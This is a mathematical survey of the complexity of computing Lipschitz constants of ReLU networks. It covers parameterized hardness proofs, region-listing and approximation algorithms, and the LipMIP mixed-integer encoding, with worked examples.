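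We can also see the difference in the subset sums. We maximize one coordinate of the sum by taking exactly the weight vectors that are positive in that coordinate, and minimize it by taking exactly those that are negative. The constant in the 1-norm is the largest absolute value we get by doing this for every coordinate. For the infinity-norm, we have to maximize the sum of the absolute values of all the coordinates, and a vector that increases one of them may reduce another. But if we fix the sign of each coordinate with a sign vector $c$, the best choice is every weight vector $a_r$ with $c^\top a_r>0$. There are $2^d$ sign vectors to try.

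For an image with 784 pixels, the 1-norm takes 1,568 evaluations of $f_0$, while the infinity-norm would take $2^{784}$. With 20 inputs, the infinity-norm takes about a million evaluations, however wide the network is.

Froese and colleagues extend both algorithms to convex networks of any depth. They use a result from Hertrich and Loho (2024), *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, which relates the size of a convex network to the number of inequalities needed to describe the polytope of its gradients when extra variables are allowed. Their method solves $2d$ linear programs for the 1-norm and $2^d$ for the infinity-norm. However, a forward pass can replace each linear program, because the formula with $f_0$ holds at every depth and the optimum of each program is the output of $f_0$ at one corner.

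### A selector for the 2-norm

The activation pattern of $f_0$ changes only where the input crosses one of $n$ hyperplanes through the origin, and an exact algorithm for the 2-norm can use this. The hyperplanes create at most $2\sum_{j=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{j}$ patterns, which is about $n^{d-1}$ when $d$ is fixed. With 100 units and three inputs, the bound is 9,902. *Open Problem: Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Zonotope Problems* (Froese et al., 2025) posed the open question of whether the dependence on $d$ could be separated from $n$.

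Das and colleagues list four proofs from the summer of 2026 that answer the question by showing W[1]-hardness for the 2-norm. An automated AI pipeline produced the first in July, and proofs by Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, by Cao, Qi and Wang, and by Das and colleagues themselves followed in August. They also report that language models, given fairly simple prompts, had found the first versions of their own two reductions in May.

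A hardness proof has to encode the choice of exactly one of $m$ candidates, such as one vertex of a graph. This is awkward with a zonotope, because each weight vector can be included in the sum or left out independently of the others. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana solve this by placing $m$ points on a circle, adding the opposite points, and connecting neighbours to form a polygon with $2m$ corners. One edge vector from each parallel pair is enough to generate this polygon as a zonotope.

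For three candidates, the points can be (0, 1), (−3/5, 4/5) and (−4/5, 3/5), which give the edge vectors (−3/5, −1/5), (−1/5, −1/5) and (4/5, −8/5). Adding each subset of these vectors to (0, 1) gives eight sums. Six of them are the corners, which are the three points and their opposites, all at distance 1 from the centre. The other two, (−1/5, 4/5) and its opposite, are at distance 0.82. Maximizing the length therefore always gives a corner, and each corner stands for one candidate. In general, the squared length of a sum that is not a corner is below the squared radius by at least a fraction $1/(6(m^2+1)^2)$ of the squared radius.

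The selector must also pass its choice of candidate to the rest of the network, so Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana attach extra coordinates to each corner before computing the edge vectors. The first two coordinates work as before, and when the sum reaches a corner, the extra coordinates contain that corner's label. If two selectors have labels of length 1 in the same coordinates, the squared length of the labels' sum is 4 when the labels agree and less when they do not.

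These parts can encode the search for a small pattern in a large graph, where the pattern has $k$ vertices and every vertex has three neighbors. Each pattern vertex has a selector that chooses a vertex of the large graph, and each pattern edge has one that chooses an edge. Shared coordinates check that each chosen edge ends at the chosen vertices. The $5k/2$ selectors use $5k$ coordinates, the $3k$ checks use $6k$, and one more coordinate fixes the starting points. The longest subset sum reaches a known length exactly when the large graph contains the pattern. Since the network has only $11k+1$ inputs and the pattern problem is W[1]-hard in $k$, computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in the input dimension $d$.

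Das and colleagues need only $2k$ inputs for a clique of size $k$. They work directly with $f_0$ on the Euclidean sphere. One part of their network is largest at exactly the points that encode one vertex of each colour, up to signs. A second part, multiplied by a small number, adds a bonus for each adjacent pair of chosen vertices.

A convex network can add such bonuses in an arbitrary pattern. The average of $|w^\top x|$ over all directions $w$ is the same for every $x$ on the sphere. Slightly changing the weight of each direction can produce any small deviation from this constant at finitely many points, provided that no two are parallel. So the network can have the value 1 at some chosen points and $1+\delta$ at the others, for a small enough $\delta$, without a negative output weight.

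### From the 2-norm to every p between 1 and infinity

Cao, Qi and Wang proved W[1]-hardness for every rational $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, and Das and colleagues proved the same by a short reduction from the 2-norm. For any vector $x$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, put the numbers $1+\varepsilon x_i$ and $1-\varepsilon x_i$ into one vector with $2d$ entries. The sum of the $p$-th powers of its entries is approximately

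$$2d+p(p-1)\,\varepsilon^2\,\|x\|_2^2 .$$

Finding the largest p-norm among these vectors therefore finds the largest 2-norm among the original ones. The construction adds one all-ones weight vector, scales each original weight vector by $\varepsilon$, and stacks it on top of its negative, so the number of inputs only doubles.

This argument does not work for $p=1$ because the factor $p(p-1)$ in the formula is zero, and $|1+t|+|1-t|=2$ for every small $t$. It does not work for $p=\infty$ either, because the norm has flat faces and therefore no such expansion. Here $p$ is the exponent of the dual norm, but the dual of a p-norm with $1<p<\infty$ also has an exponent in this range, so the result covers the Lipschitz constants too.

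A similar division exists for polytopes given by inequalities instead of weight vectors. *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) proved that finding the largest p-norm in such a polytope is fixed-parameter tractable for $p=1$ and W[1]-hard for every whole number $p\ge2$. This result did not settle the question for zonotopes, because a zonotope with a short list of generating vectors may need exponentially many inequalities.

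### Linear maps with several outputs

A linear map $x\mapsto Ax$ has the same Jacobian everywhere, so there are no regions to search. Its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of $A$, which is still NP-hard to compute for some pairs of norms.

| Input norm | Outputs in the 1-norm | Outputs in the 2-norm | Outputs in the infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | largest 1-norm of a column | largest 2-norm of a column | largest absolute entry |
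| 2-norm | NP-hard | largest singular value | largest 2-norm of a row |
| infinity-norm | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest 1-norm of a row |

The first row is easy because the ball of the 1-norm has only $2d$ corners. The last column is easy because we can maximize each output separately. Jiří Rohn proved in 2000 that the problem is NP-hard for infinity-norm inputs and 1-norm outputs. Daureen Steinberg showed in 2005 that it is NP-hard whenever the input norm has a larger exponent than the output norm, which covers all three hard cases in the table. Julien Hendrickx and Alex Olshevsky proved in 2010 that even with the same $p$-norm on both sides, approximating the operator norm to arbitrary precision is NP-hard for every rational $p$ other than 1 and 2.

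Maximum cut gives a short proof for all three cases. Let $C$ have one row per edge of a graph, with a 1 and a −1 in the columns of the two endpoints. If a sign vector $s$ describes a cut, then $Cs$ has an entry of 2 or −2 for each cut edge and 0 for every other edge. If the largest cut has $c$ edges, the norm of $C$ from infinity to 2 is therefore $2\sqrt c$. Transposing a matrix swaps the two norms and replaces each by its dual, so the norm of $C^\top$ from 2 to 1 is also $2\sqrt c$. For the remaining case, the norm of $C^\top C$ from infinity to 1 is $4c$.

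A convex network with two hidden units per row of $A$ can compute the 1-norm of $Ax$, which is $\sum_i|a_i^\top x|$, where the $a_i$ are the rows of $A$. This network has the same Lipschitz constant as the linear map $x \mapsto Ax$ with the 1-norm on its outputs, so the second and fourth rows of the first table agree. The proof of Das and colleagues also applies to linear maps, since their network is a sum of absolute values. Computing the operator norm from 2 to 1 is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. If the infinity-norm measures the inputs, checking the $2^d$ corners of the cube gives the operator norm for any output norm.

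For a network with several outputs, even after an algorithm has found the right region, computing the norm of its Jacobian can be NP-hard for some pairs of input and output norms.

### Listing the regions layer by layer

Low input dimension helps general networks in a weaker sense. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists all the linear regions in polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs and layers. The algorithm starts with the whole input space as a single region. The inputs to the first hidden layer are affine functions on this region, so each unit switches on or off along a hyperplane. With $n$ units and $d$ input dimensions, the hyperplanes cut the space into at most about $n^d$ cells. For each cell, the algorithm stores the inequalities that define it and the affine map that the network computes there.

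On each stored cell, the inputs to the next layer are again affine, so the algorithm repeats the step within the cell. It uses a linear program to discard pieces without an interior. Each layer multiplies the number of regions by at most about $n^d$, so $h$ hidden layers produce at most about $n^{hd}$ regions. After the last layer, the algorithm computes the dual norm of each stored gradient and returns the largest.

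With two inputs and 20 units per layer, this bound allows 211 regions after one layer, 44,521 after two and about 9.4 million after three. A convex network with one hidden layer has an advantage here because we can drop its biases, which removes one dimension. For three inputs and 100 units, this reduces the bound from 166,751 regions to the 9,902 mentioned above.

The relevant dimension is the rank of the first weight matrix, which can be smaller than the number of inputs. If a network has 784 inputs but its first layer uses only three linear combinations of them, the algorithm can divide a three-dimensional space into regions and then convert the gradients back to the original inputs. Having data near a low-dimensional surface does not by itself give this benefit, because the first weight matrix may still have full rank.

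Froese and colleagues argued that no exact algorithm can do much better than $n^{hd}$, because ETH rules out finding a clique of size $k$ in time $n^{o(k)}$. They encode the clique problem in a network with one hidden layer and $k+1$ inputs, so computing its Lipschitz constant in time $n^{o(d)}$ would find cliques in time $n^{o(k)}$. OpenAI's algorithm for 3SAT later refuted ETH, in October 2026, so the lower bound no longer follows. The link to cliques does not depend on ETH, so an $n^{o(d)}$ algorithm for Lipschitz constants would still give a much faster one for cliques. A smaller improvement, to $n^{cd}$ for some $c<1$, was an open question even under ETH.

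Depth makes the problem harder in the parameterized sense too. Above W[1] are the classes W[2], W[3] and so on, each containing the one before, and most researchers believe they are all different. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the exact constant of a network with $h$ hidden layers is W[$h$]-hard in the number of inputs. The typical problem in W[$h$] is to decide whether a logical formula with $h$ alternating levels of AND and OR has a solution in which exactly $k$ variables are true.

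Their network for such a formula has $k$ inputs, which hold the indices of the variables set to true. The first hidden layer decodes these indices, and each later layer evaluates one level of the formula. For instance, it computes an OR as a sum capped at 1. One further input creates a gap between the Lipschitz constants for formulas with and without a solution. From two hidden layers on, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is therefore W[$h-1$]-hard as well as NP-hard, so a small number of inputs does not make approximation easy for deep networks.

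### One input and many layers

With a single input and one hidden layer, the constant is easy to find, because $n$ units divide the line into at most $n+1$ pieces. A deep network can have exponentially many pieces. The tent map

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Each time we apply $g$ again, the number of pieces doubles. Eight hidden layers with two units each produce 256 pieces on this interval, whereas a single hidden layer with the same 16 units can produce at most 17.

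Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, use these pieces to encode logical assignments. They mainly study control systems that solve a quadratic optimization problem at every time step, and how sensitive the solution is to the measured state. As an intermediate step, they prove a hardness result for ReLU networks with one input. They start from MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible from a list, where each clause contains two variables or their negations.

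For $n$ variables, repeated tent maps divide the interval into $2^n$ small intervals, one for each assignment of true and false. For each variable, a subnetwork outputs a small tent of height 1 on every interval whose assignment makes the variable true, and 0 on the others. All these tents have the same width, with slopes $2^{n+1}$ and $-2^{n+1}$. The OR of two signals is their maximum, so a clause also produces this tent if the assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The output adds up the clauses. On each small interval, the steepest slope is then $2^{n+1}$ times the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies, and the Lipschitz constant is

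$$2^{n+1}\times\text{the largest number of clauses that one assignment satisfies}.$$

For example, two variables form four clauses that contain both of them, one for each combination of negations. Every assignment satisfies exactly three of the four, so the constant is $3\cdot2^3=24$. A network for four clauses that can all be satisfied at once would have a constant of 32.

Håstad also showed that approximating MAX-2SAT within any factor below 22/21 is NP-hard, and the same holds for the Lipschitz constant of a network with one input. The network's depth grows in proportion to the number of variables, and its weights are all 0, ±1 or ±2.

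Froese and colleagues prove the stronger result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant within any finite factor for networks with one input and unbounded depth. They encode $k$ whole numbers in the single input as the digits of one large number. The early layers extract the digits one after another, and the later layers check whether they satisfy a logical formula. As in the proof for two hidden layers, a last ReLU unit makes the constant zero exactly when the formula has no solution.

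The same packing shows that inputs and layers can replace one another. A problem with $k$ unknown numbers fits into $k$ inputs and a few layers, one input and about $k$ layers, or about $\sqrt k$ inputs and $\sqrt k$ layers. In the last case, an algorithm whose running time had an exponent proportional to the number of inputs plus the number of layers would have an exponent of only about $\sqrt k$, and would solve the original problem far faster than any known method. This is evidence that other algorithms can't avoid the product $hd$ that appears in the running time of the region-listing algorithm.

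### Approximate answers in low dimension

For convex networks with one hidden layer, a low input dimension helps much more if a small error is acceptable. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana describe a simple method for the 2-norm. It uses a finite set of directions chosen so that every direction is close to one in the set. For each chosen direction $u$, the method adds up all weight vectors with a positive component along $u$, and it returns the length of the longest sum. If the chosen direction nearest the best direction is at distance $\rho$ from it, measured between unit vectors, the result is at least $1-\rho^2/2$ times the true constant.

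Because the loss depends on the square of $\rho$, the directions can be fairly far apart. With two inputs, 23 evenly spaced directions guarantee an error of at most 1 per cent, regardless of the number of hidden units. In $d$ dimensions, the number of directions grows roughly like $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$ for a relative error $\varepsilon$, so for any fixed accuracy the method is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$. Das and colleagues report that Cao, Qi and Wang obtain a deterministic algorithm with the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ for every rational $p$ between 1 and infinity.

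Randomized algorithms work for every norm. Vladimir Shenmaier published one in 2018 that samples directions and takes time $(1+2/\varepsilon)^d$, up to a polynomial factor. Froese and colleagues instead shrink the hidden layer. We can write a bias-free convex network as a linear function plus a sum of absolute values:

$$f_0(x)=\tfrac12\sum_r a_r^\top x+\tfrac12\sum_r|a_r^\top x| .$$

A known sampling method replaces the second sum with one that has only about $d\log d/\varepsilon^2$ terms. With high probability, the two sums differ by at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ at every input. One can then list all the patterns of the smaller network. In the paper's formula for the smaller zonotope, the vector representing the linear part appears in every term, but it should appear only once, as a fixed shift. With that change, the approximation guarantee for the constant still holds up to a slightly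 larger error. Froese and colleagues note that the method has a longer worst-case running time than Shenmaier's but may be faster in practice.

High accuracy still requires a lot of computation. Reducing the error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent multiplies the number of directions by about $10^{d-1}$, which is a billion for ten inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable. If they are not, no deterministic algorithm for the 2-norm runs in time $g(d)$ times a polynomial in the network size and $1/\varepsilon$ whose degree is independent of $d$.

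The proof uses the bound on a selector's loss when it misses a corner. This loss and the loss from mismatched labels are only polynomially small, so the constants of networks with and without the pattern differ by a relative amount $1/N$, where $N$ is polynomial in the size of the graph. An approximation algorithm with $\varepsilon$ slightly below $1/N$ can therefore distinguish the two cases. If its running time depended on $1/\varepsilon$ only through a polynomial of fixed degree, it would solve the pattern problem in fixed-parameter time. A construction with an exponentially small gap would not have ruled out such an algorithm.

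Mixed output weights make approximation harder, even with one hidden layer. In the clique network of Froese and colleagues, the two possible constants differ by a relative amount of $1/T^2$, which depends on the clique size $k$ but not on the graph size. An algorithm that achieves every accuracy $\varepsilon$ in time $g(d,1/\varepsilon)$ times a fixed polynomial would therefore find cliques in fixed-parameter time, however fast $g$ grows. Convex networks have such algorithms. For mixed weights, the clique network does not settle whether a single fixed accuracy such as 1 per cent is also hard to achieve, because its gap falls below 1 per cent once $k$ exceeds 4.

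## How does a mixed-integer program encode the Jacobian?

Listing the linear regions works for networks with few inputs, but an image classifier has hundreds of inputs and far too many regions to list. An exact method can still skip most regions if it can prove that whole groups of them contain no large gradient. LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, leaves this search to a general-purpose solver. It writes the network, its gradient and the gradient's norm as a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Solvers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, computes an upper bound for each, and discards the cases that cannot contain the optimum.

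Jordan and Dimakis prove in Theorem 5 that, for a single-output network in general position and a bounded polytope of inputs, the optimal value of the program is the local Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm or the infinity-norm. Writing the program down takes little time, and the exponential running time comes only from solving it.

### The forward pass

The network has $h$ hidden layers, weight matrices $W_i$, biases $b_i$ and output weights $c$. Layer $i$ computes $z_i=W_io_{i-1}+b_i$ and $o_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$, starting from the input $o_0=x$, and the output is $c^\top o_h$.

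Jordan and Dimakis build the program from three operators. The affine operator multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, so it needs only an equality constraint. The conditional operator turns a unit's input $z$ into a binary variable $a$, which must be 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if $z$ is negative, and may be either if $z$ is zero. The switch operator multiplies a number by a binary variable. A ReLU is a conditional followed by a switch, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=z\cdot a$.

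Linear constraints can express the conditional if we know numbers $l<0<u$ such that $z$ stays between $l$ and $u$ over the whole input region:

$$l(1-a)\le z\le u\,a,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

When $a=1$, this becomes $0\le z\le u$, and when $a=0$, it becomes $l\le z\le 0$. The appendix of Jordan and Dimakis instead gives $z\ge(a-1)u$ and $z\le a(1-l)-1$. Implementing these would be a mistake because when $a=0$, the second requires $z\le-1$, so a unit could never be off when its input is between −1 and 0.

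The switch $y=z\cdot a$ takes four inequalities:

| Inequality | If a = 1 | If a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $y\le u\,a$ | $y\le u$ | $y\le 0$ |
| $y\ge l\,a$ | $y\ge l$ | $y\ge 0$ |
| $y\le z-l(1-a)$ | $y\le z$ | $y\le z-l$ |
| $y\ge z-u(1-a)$ | $y\ge z$ | $y\ge z-u$ |

If $a=1$, the last two rows force $y=z$ and the first two hold anyway. If $a=0$, the first two rows force $y=0$ and the last two hold anyway. The switch works for any valid bounds, even if $l$ and $u$ have the same sign.

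In the forward pass, four inequalities are enough for the conditional and the switch together. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use

$$y\ge z,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad y\le u\,a .$$

The constraints give $y=z$ and $z\ge0$ when $a=1$, and $y=0$ and $z\le0$ when $a=0$. Jordan and Dimakis also give a four-inequality shortcut for any function with one kink. As printed, however, it lets the solver choose either linear piece at any input, so a ReLU unit could output −0.5.

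### The backward pass

Programs that verify robustness, such as the one of Tjeng and colleagues, stop here, because they only need the network's output. LipMIP goes on to compute the gradient inside the same program. The chain rule starts from the output weights and works back to the input:

$$Y_{h+1}=c,\qquad Y_i=W_i^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(a_i)\,Y_{i+1},\qquad \nabla f(x)=Y_1 .$$

Here $a_i$ is the vector of on/off variables of layer $i$. (The recursion in the paper has an index off by one, so the shapes of its matrices do not match.) Every step is a switch followed by an affine map, so the encoding can reuse the constraints from the forward pass.

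The two passes must share the same on/off variables. The forward pass allows only patterns that some input in the region produces, and the backward pass computes the gradient for that pattern. If the backward pass had its own free variables, it could use any pattern, and the program would return the all-patterns bound.

In the last hidden layer, the switch multiplies the constants $c$ by on/off variables, which is already linear. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs no switch constraints in its backward pass. With two hidden layers, products of on/off variables appear. Consider

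$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-1\big),$$

and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ belong to the inner units and $a'$ to the outer one. The backward pass carries the value $a'$ to both inner units, and the first of them multiplies it by $a_1$. Since $a'$ lies between 0 and 1, the four switch inequalities become $0\le y_1\le a_1$ and $a'+a_1-1\le y_1\le a'$. They make $y_1$ equal to 1 if both units are on and 0 otherwise. With $y_2$ defined in the same way, the gradient is $(y_1+y_2,\ y_1-y_2)$.

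The program can leave out derivatives between 0 and 1 at a unit's kink, since they never increase the largest norm. For networks that may not be in general position, Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, suggest requiring every unit's input to be at least some margin away from zero. The program then finds only gradients that the network really has, so its optimum is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Without the margin, the optimum is an upper bound, and if the two bounds agree, the value is exact. But too large a margin excludes small regions. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere. If the inputs to both units must have absolute value greater than 1, no $x$ between −1 and 1 qualifies, and the program returns 0 instead of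 1.

### Where the bounds come from

Every inequality above depends on the bounds $l$ and $u$, so LipMIP computes them before it calls the solver. Jordan and Dimakis use interval propagation. Suppose each input coordinate lies within a radius $r_j$ of a centre $m_j$. After an affine map, the vectors of centres and radii are

$$m'=Wm+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A unit whose interval is entirely positive is always on, and its output has the same interval. A unit whose interval is entirely negative is always off and outputs 0. For any other unit, the output interval runs from 0 to $u$.

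The backward pass works in the same way, starting from $c$. An undecided unit may pass on its value or replace it with zero, so its interval expands to include zero. The pass ends with an interval for each entry of the gradient. Adding up the largest absolute value in each interval already gives an upper bound on the infinity-norm constant, which is the bound used by an earlier method called FastLip. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) restates this bound for one hidden layer. The always-on units contribute a fixed amount to each gradient entry. The undecided units can lower the entry by at most the sum of their negative contributions and raise it by at most the sum of their positive ones.

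A unit that never switches within the region needs no binary variable, because its $a$ is a known constant. Its ReLU becomes $y=z$ or $y=0$, and in the backward pass it correspondingly leaves the gradient unchanged or sets it to zero. Each such unit halves the number of activation patterns the solver might have to consider.

Interval propagation is exact for the first hidden layer, because the inputs in a box vary independently. It becomes loose in later layers, whose inputs depend on one another. On the box with $x_1$ from 0.1 to 1 and $x_2$ from −1 to 1, each inner unit of $F$ outputs between 0 and 2, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 4 on their sum. The sum never exceeds 2, because the inner units cannot both be large at the same input. If the outer unit had a bias of −3 instead of −1, it would always be off on this box, but interval propagation could not rule out that it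 turns on.

A linear program can settle such cases. *DCEmbed* (2026) describes the usual procedure, optimization-based bound tightening, which goes through the hidden layers in order and minimizes and maximizes each unit's input subject to the constraints of the earlier layers. In the example, relaxing the inner on/off variables to any value from 0 to 1 gives a maximum sum of about 2.62. The true maximum is 2, but 2.62 is still below 3, which is enough to prove that the outer unit is always off.

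Tightening the bounds takes time because each unit needs two linear programs. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with intervals and use linear programs only for units that the intervals leave undecided. In their robustness tests on a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, this cut the average time for computing bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image. They also found that tighter bounds make the solver faster. On average, it explored two cases and took 0.08 seconds with bounds computed for a small neighbourhood of each image, compared with 650 cases and 56 seconds with bounds computed for all possible images.

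Because the bounds must be finite, LipMIP computes local constants. Jordan and Dimakis tried to find global constants for small random networks by using a large box that extended 1,000 in every direction from the origin. But a large box makes $l$ and $u$ large, which weakens the program and makes numerical errors more likely. Solvers accept a value such as 0.00001 as zero, so if $u$ is 100,000, the constraint $z\le u\,a$ lets a unit count as off while it receives an input of 1.

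### The norm as the objective

For the infinity-norm constant, the objective is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Absolute values are easy to minimize because the constraints $t\ge g$ and $t\ge-g$ keep $t$ at or above $|g|$, and minimizing $t$ brings it down to $|g|$. Tjeng and colleagues therefore need no extra binary variables for the norm when they look for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. But if $t$ is maximized, these constraints let it grow without limit. It also needs the constraint $t\le|g|$, which linear constraints alone cannot express because the region under the V-shaped graph of $|g|$ is not convex.

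The remedy is one more binary variable $s$ for the sign of each entry. If $g$ lies between $L<0$ and $U>0$, the constraints are

$$t\le g-2L(1-s),\qquad t\le -g+2U\,s .$$

The two inequalities imply $t\le g$ when $s=1$ and $t\le-g$ when $s=0$. The solver maximizes, so it chooses the sign that allows the larger $t$, which is $|g|$. Sbihi and colleagues list six inequalities that fully define the absolute value, but maximization needs only these two. An entry whose interval does not contain zero has a known sign, so it needs no sign variable.

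The 1-norm constant is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. Jordan and Dimakis compute this maximum two values at a time, using $\max(p,q)=p+\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$. Tjeng and colleagues instead assign a binary variable to each candidate for the maximum, require exactly one of them to be 1, and drop any candidate whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. Another option is to solve $2d$ separate programs, which maximize $g_1$, $-g_1$, $g_2$ and so on, and need no extra variables.

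A reviewer of Jordan and Dimakis's paper asked for explicit bounds on the size of the program, which we can easily calculate from the constraints given here. Their classifier for handwritten digits has 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, and we can treat the difference between its two outputs as the single output.

| Part of the program | Binary variables | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
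| Hidden layers 1 and 2, forward | 40 | 160 |
| Hidden layer 3, conditional only | 20 | 40 |
| Switches in the backward pass | 0 | 160 |
| Absolute values of 784 gradient entries | 784 | 1,568 |
| Total | 844 | 1,928 |

These are the numbers before interval propagation removes anything. Most of the binary variables come from the norm rather than the network, so knowing the signs of the gradient's entries can help as much as knowing which units are on.

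### The running example on a box

Return to $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ on the box with $x_1$ in [0.1, 1] and $x_2$ in [−1, 1]. The centre is (0.55, 0) and the radii are 0.45 and 1, so the first two units receive values between −0.9 and 2, and the third receives values between 0.1 and 1. The third unit is always on. The gradient is therefore

$$g=(a_1+a_2-1,\ a_1-a_2),$$

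and intervals put both entries between −1 and 1. The complete program is

$$\begin{aligned}\max\quad & t_1+t_2\\ \text{subject to}\quad & -0.9(1-a_1)\le x_1+x_2\le 2a_1,\\ & -0.9(1-a_2)\le x_1-x_2\le 2a_2,\\ & t_1\le g_1+2(1-s_1),\quad t_1\le -g_1+2s_1,\\ & t_2\le g_2+2(1-s_2),\quad t_2\le -g_2+2s_2,\end{aligned}$$

with $x$ in the box and $a_1,a_2,s_1,s_2$ each 0 or 1.

| a₁ | a₂ | An input that allows it | Gradient | t₁ + t₂ |
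|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | (0.5, −0.8) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | none | (−1, 0) | – |

If both variables were 0, then $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ would both be at most 0, and adding them would give $x_1\le0$. The exact infinity-norm constant on the box is 1.

Interval propagation alone gives 2, because it treats the two entries of the gradient as independent. The first entry has absolute value 1 only if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equal, and the second only if they differ. The program uses the same $a_1$ and $a_2$ in both entries, so the entries cannot both have absolute value 1.

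The box starts at 0.1 because the third unit's input is exactly zero on the edge $x_1=0$, so the program could treat that unit as off there. At (0, 0.5) it would then find the gradient (1, 1) of the neighbouring wedge and return 2. Theorem 5 allows for this because it refers to an open neighbourhood of the polytope, which extends slightly into that wedge. The constant over the interior of a box starting at 0 would still be 1. An implementation that fixes every unit with $l\ge0$ as always on, as Tjeng and colleagues do, would return 1, while one that requires $l>0$, as Jordan and Dimakis do, would return 2. It is safest to choose a region whose sides do not lie on a switching surface.

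The published code, *LipMIP + ZLip* (revbucket, 2020), handles networks in PyTorch and passes the program to the commercial solver Gurobi.

### Relaxing the program

If we let every binary variable take any value from 0 to 1, the program becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Every solution of the original program is still allowed, so the maximum cannot decrease and is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis call this method LipLP.

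In the example, LipLP returns 2, the same as interval propagation. One optimal solution is the input (0.5, 0) with all four binary variables at 1/2. The relaxed gradient is (0, 0), but the constraints allow $t_1=t_2=1$ because relaxing the sign variables replaces the V-shaped graph of the absolute value with the straight line between its endpoints. Over the interval from −1 to 1, this line is constant at 1. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same line to bound gradients without an integer solver.

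LipLP gives a tighter bound when the signs are known. Suppose we cut the box along $x_2=0$. In the upper half, $x_1+x_2$ is always positive, so $a_1=1$ and the gradient is $(a_2,\ 1-a_2)$. Neither entry can be negative, so we need no sign variables, and the objective is $a_2+(1-a_2)=1$ for every value of $a_2$. LipLP is exact there, while interval propagation still gives 2. The lower half works the same way, so two linear programs prove that the constant on the whole box is 1.

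LipLP's advantage over interval bounds can disappear on trained networks. In Jordan and Dimakis's 1-norm experiments, LipLP and FastLip had identical errors, and one reviewer saw no clear reason to prefer LipLP, since FastLip is much faster.

The relaxation of the forward pass loses accuracy too. For a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ with both inputs between −1 and 1, the bounds are $l=-2$ and $u=2$. At the input (1, −1) the unit outputs 0, but the relaxed constraints allow any output from 0 to 1 because they use only the range of the sum, not the ranges of the separate inputs. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that this relaxation can be arbitrarily bad, even for a fixed number of inputs.

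Extra inequalities can tighten the relaxation of a single unit. In this example, the output can never exceed $1+x_2$, because $x_1$ is at most 1, and adding that constraint forces the output at (1, −1) down to 0. The number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a solver adds only those that its current relaxed solution violates. The survey also describes a formulation that achieves the same tightness by giving each unit its own copies of its inputs, but in experiments it often performs worse than expected. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) cautions that tighter formulations let the solver discard more cases, but larger formulations make each case slower to solve. None of these refinements changes LipMIP's exact optimum, only the time needed to reach it.

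### Stopping early

Branch and bound uses the linear relaxation repeatedly. It fixes some binary variables, relaxes the others, and takes the value of the relaxed program as an upper bound for that case. On the example it can finish without ever fixing $a_1$ or $a_2$:

| Fixed variables | Value of the relaxed program |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| s₁ = 1 | 2 |
| s₁ = 0 | 1.9 |
| s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 | 1 |
| s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0 | 1 |
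| s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 | 1 |
| s₁ = 0, s₂ = 0 | 1 |

The solver splits the case with the highest bound first. Once it has split $s_1=1$ into two cases with bound 1, it has found a gradient of norm 1, and the only open case is $s_1=0$, with bound 1.9. If we stop it then, we know the constant lies between 1 and 1.9. The optimality gap, the difference between the two bounds relative to the best solution so far, is 90 per cent. Splitting the last open case reduces the gap to zero.

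The solver's lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant are valid whenever it is stopped. The lower bound is the norm of a gradient the network attains at some input, at least when the network is in general position, and the upper bound covers every case the solver has not yet examined.

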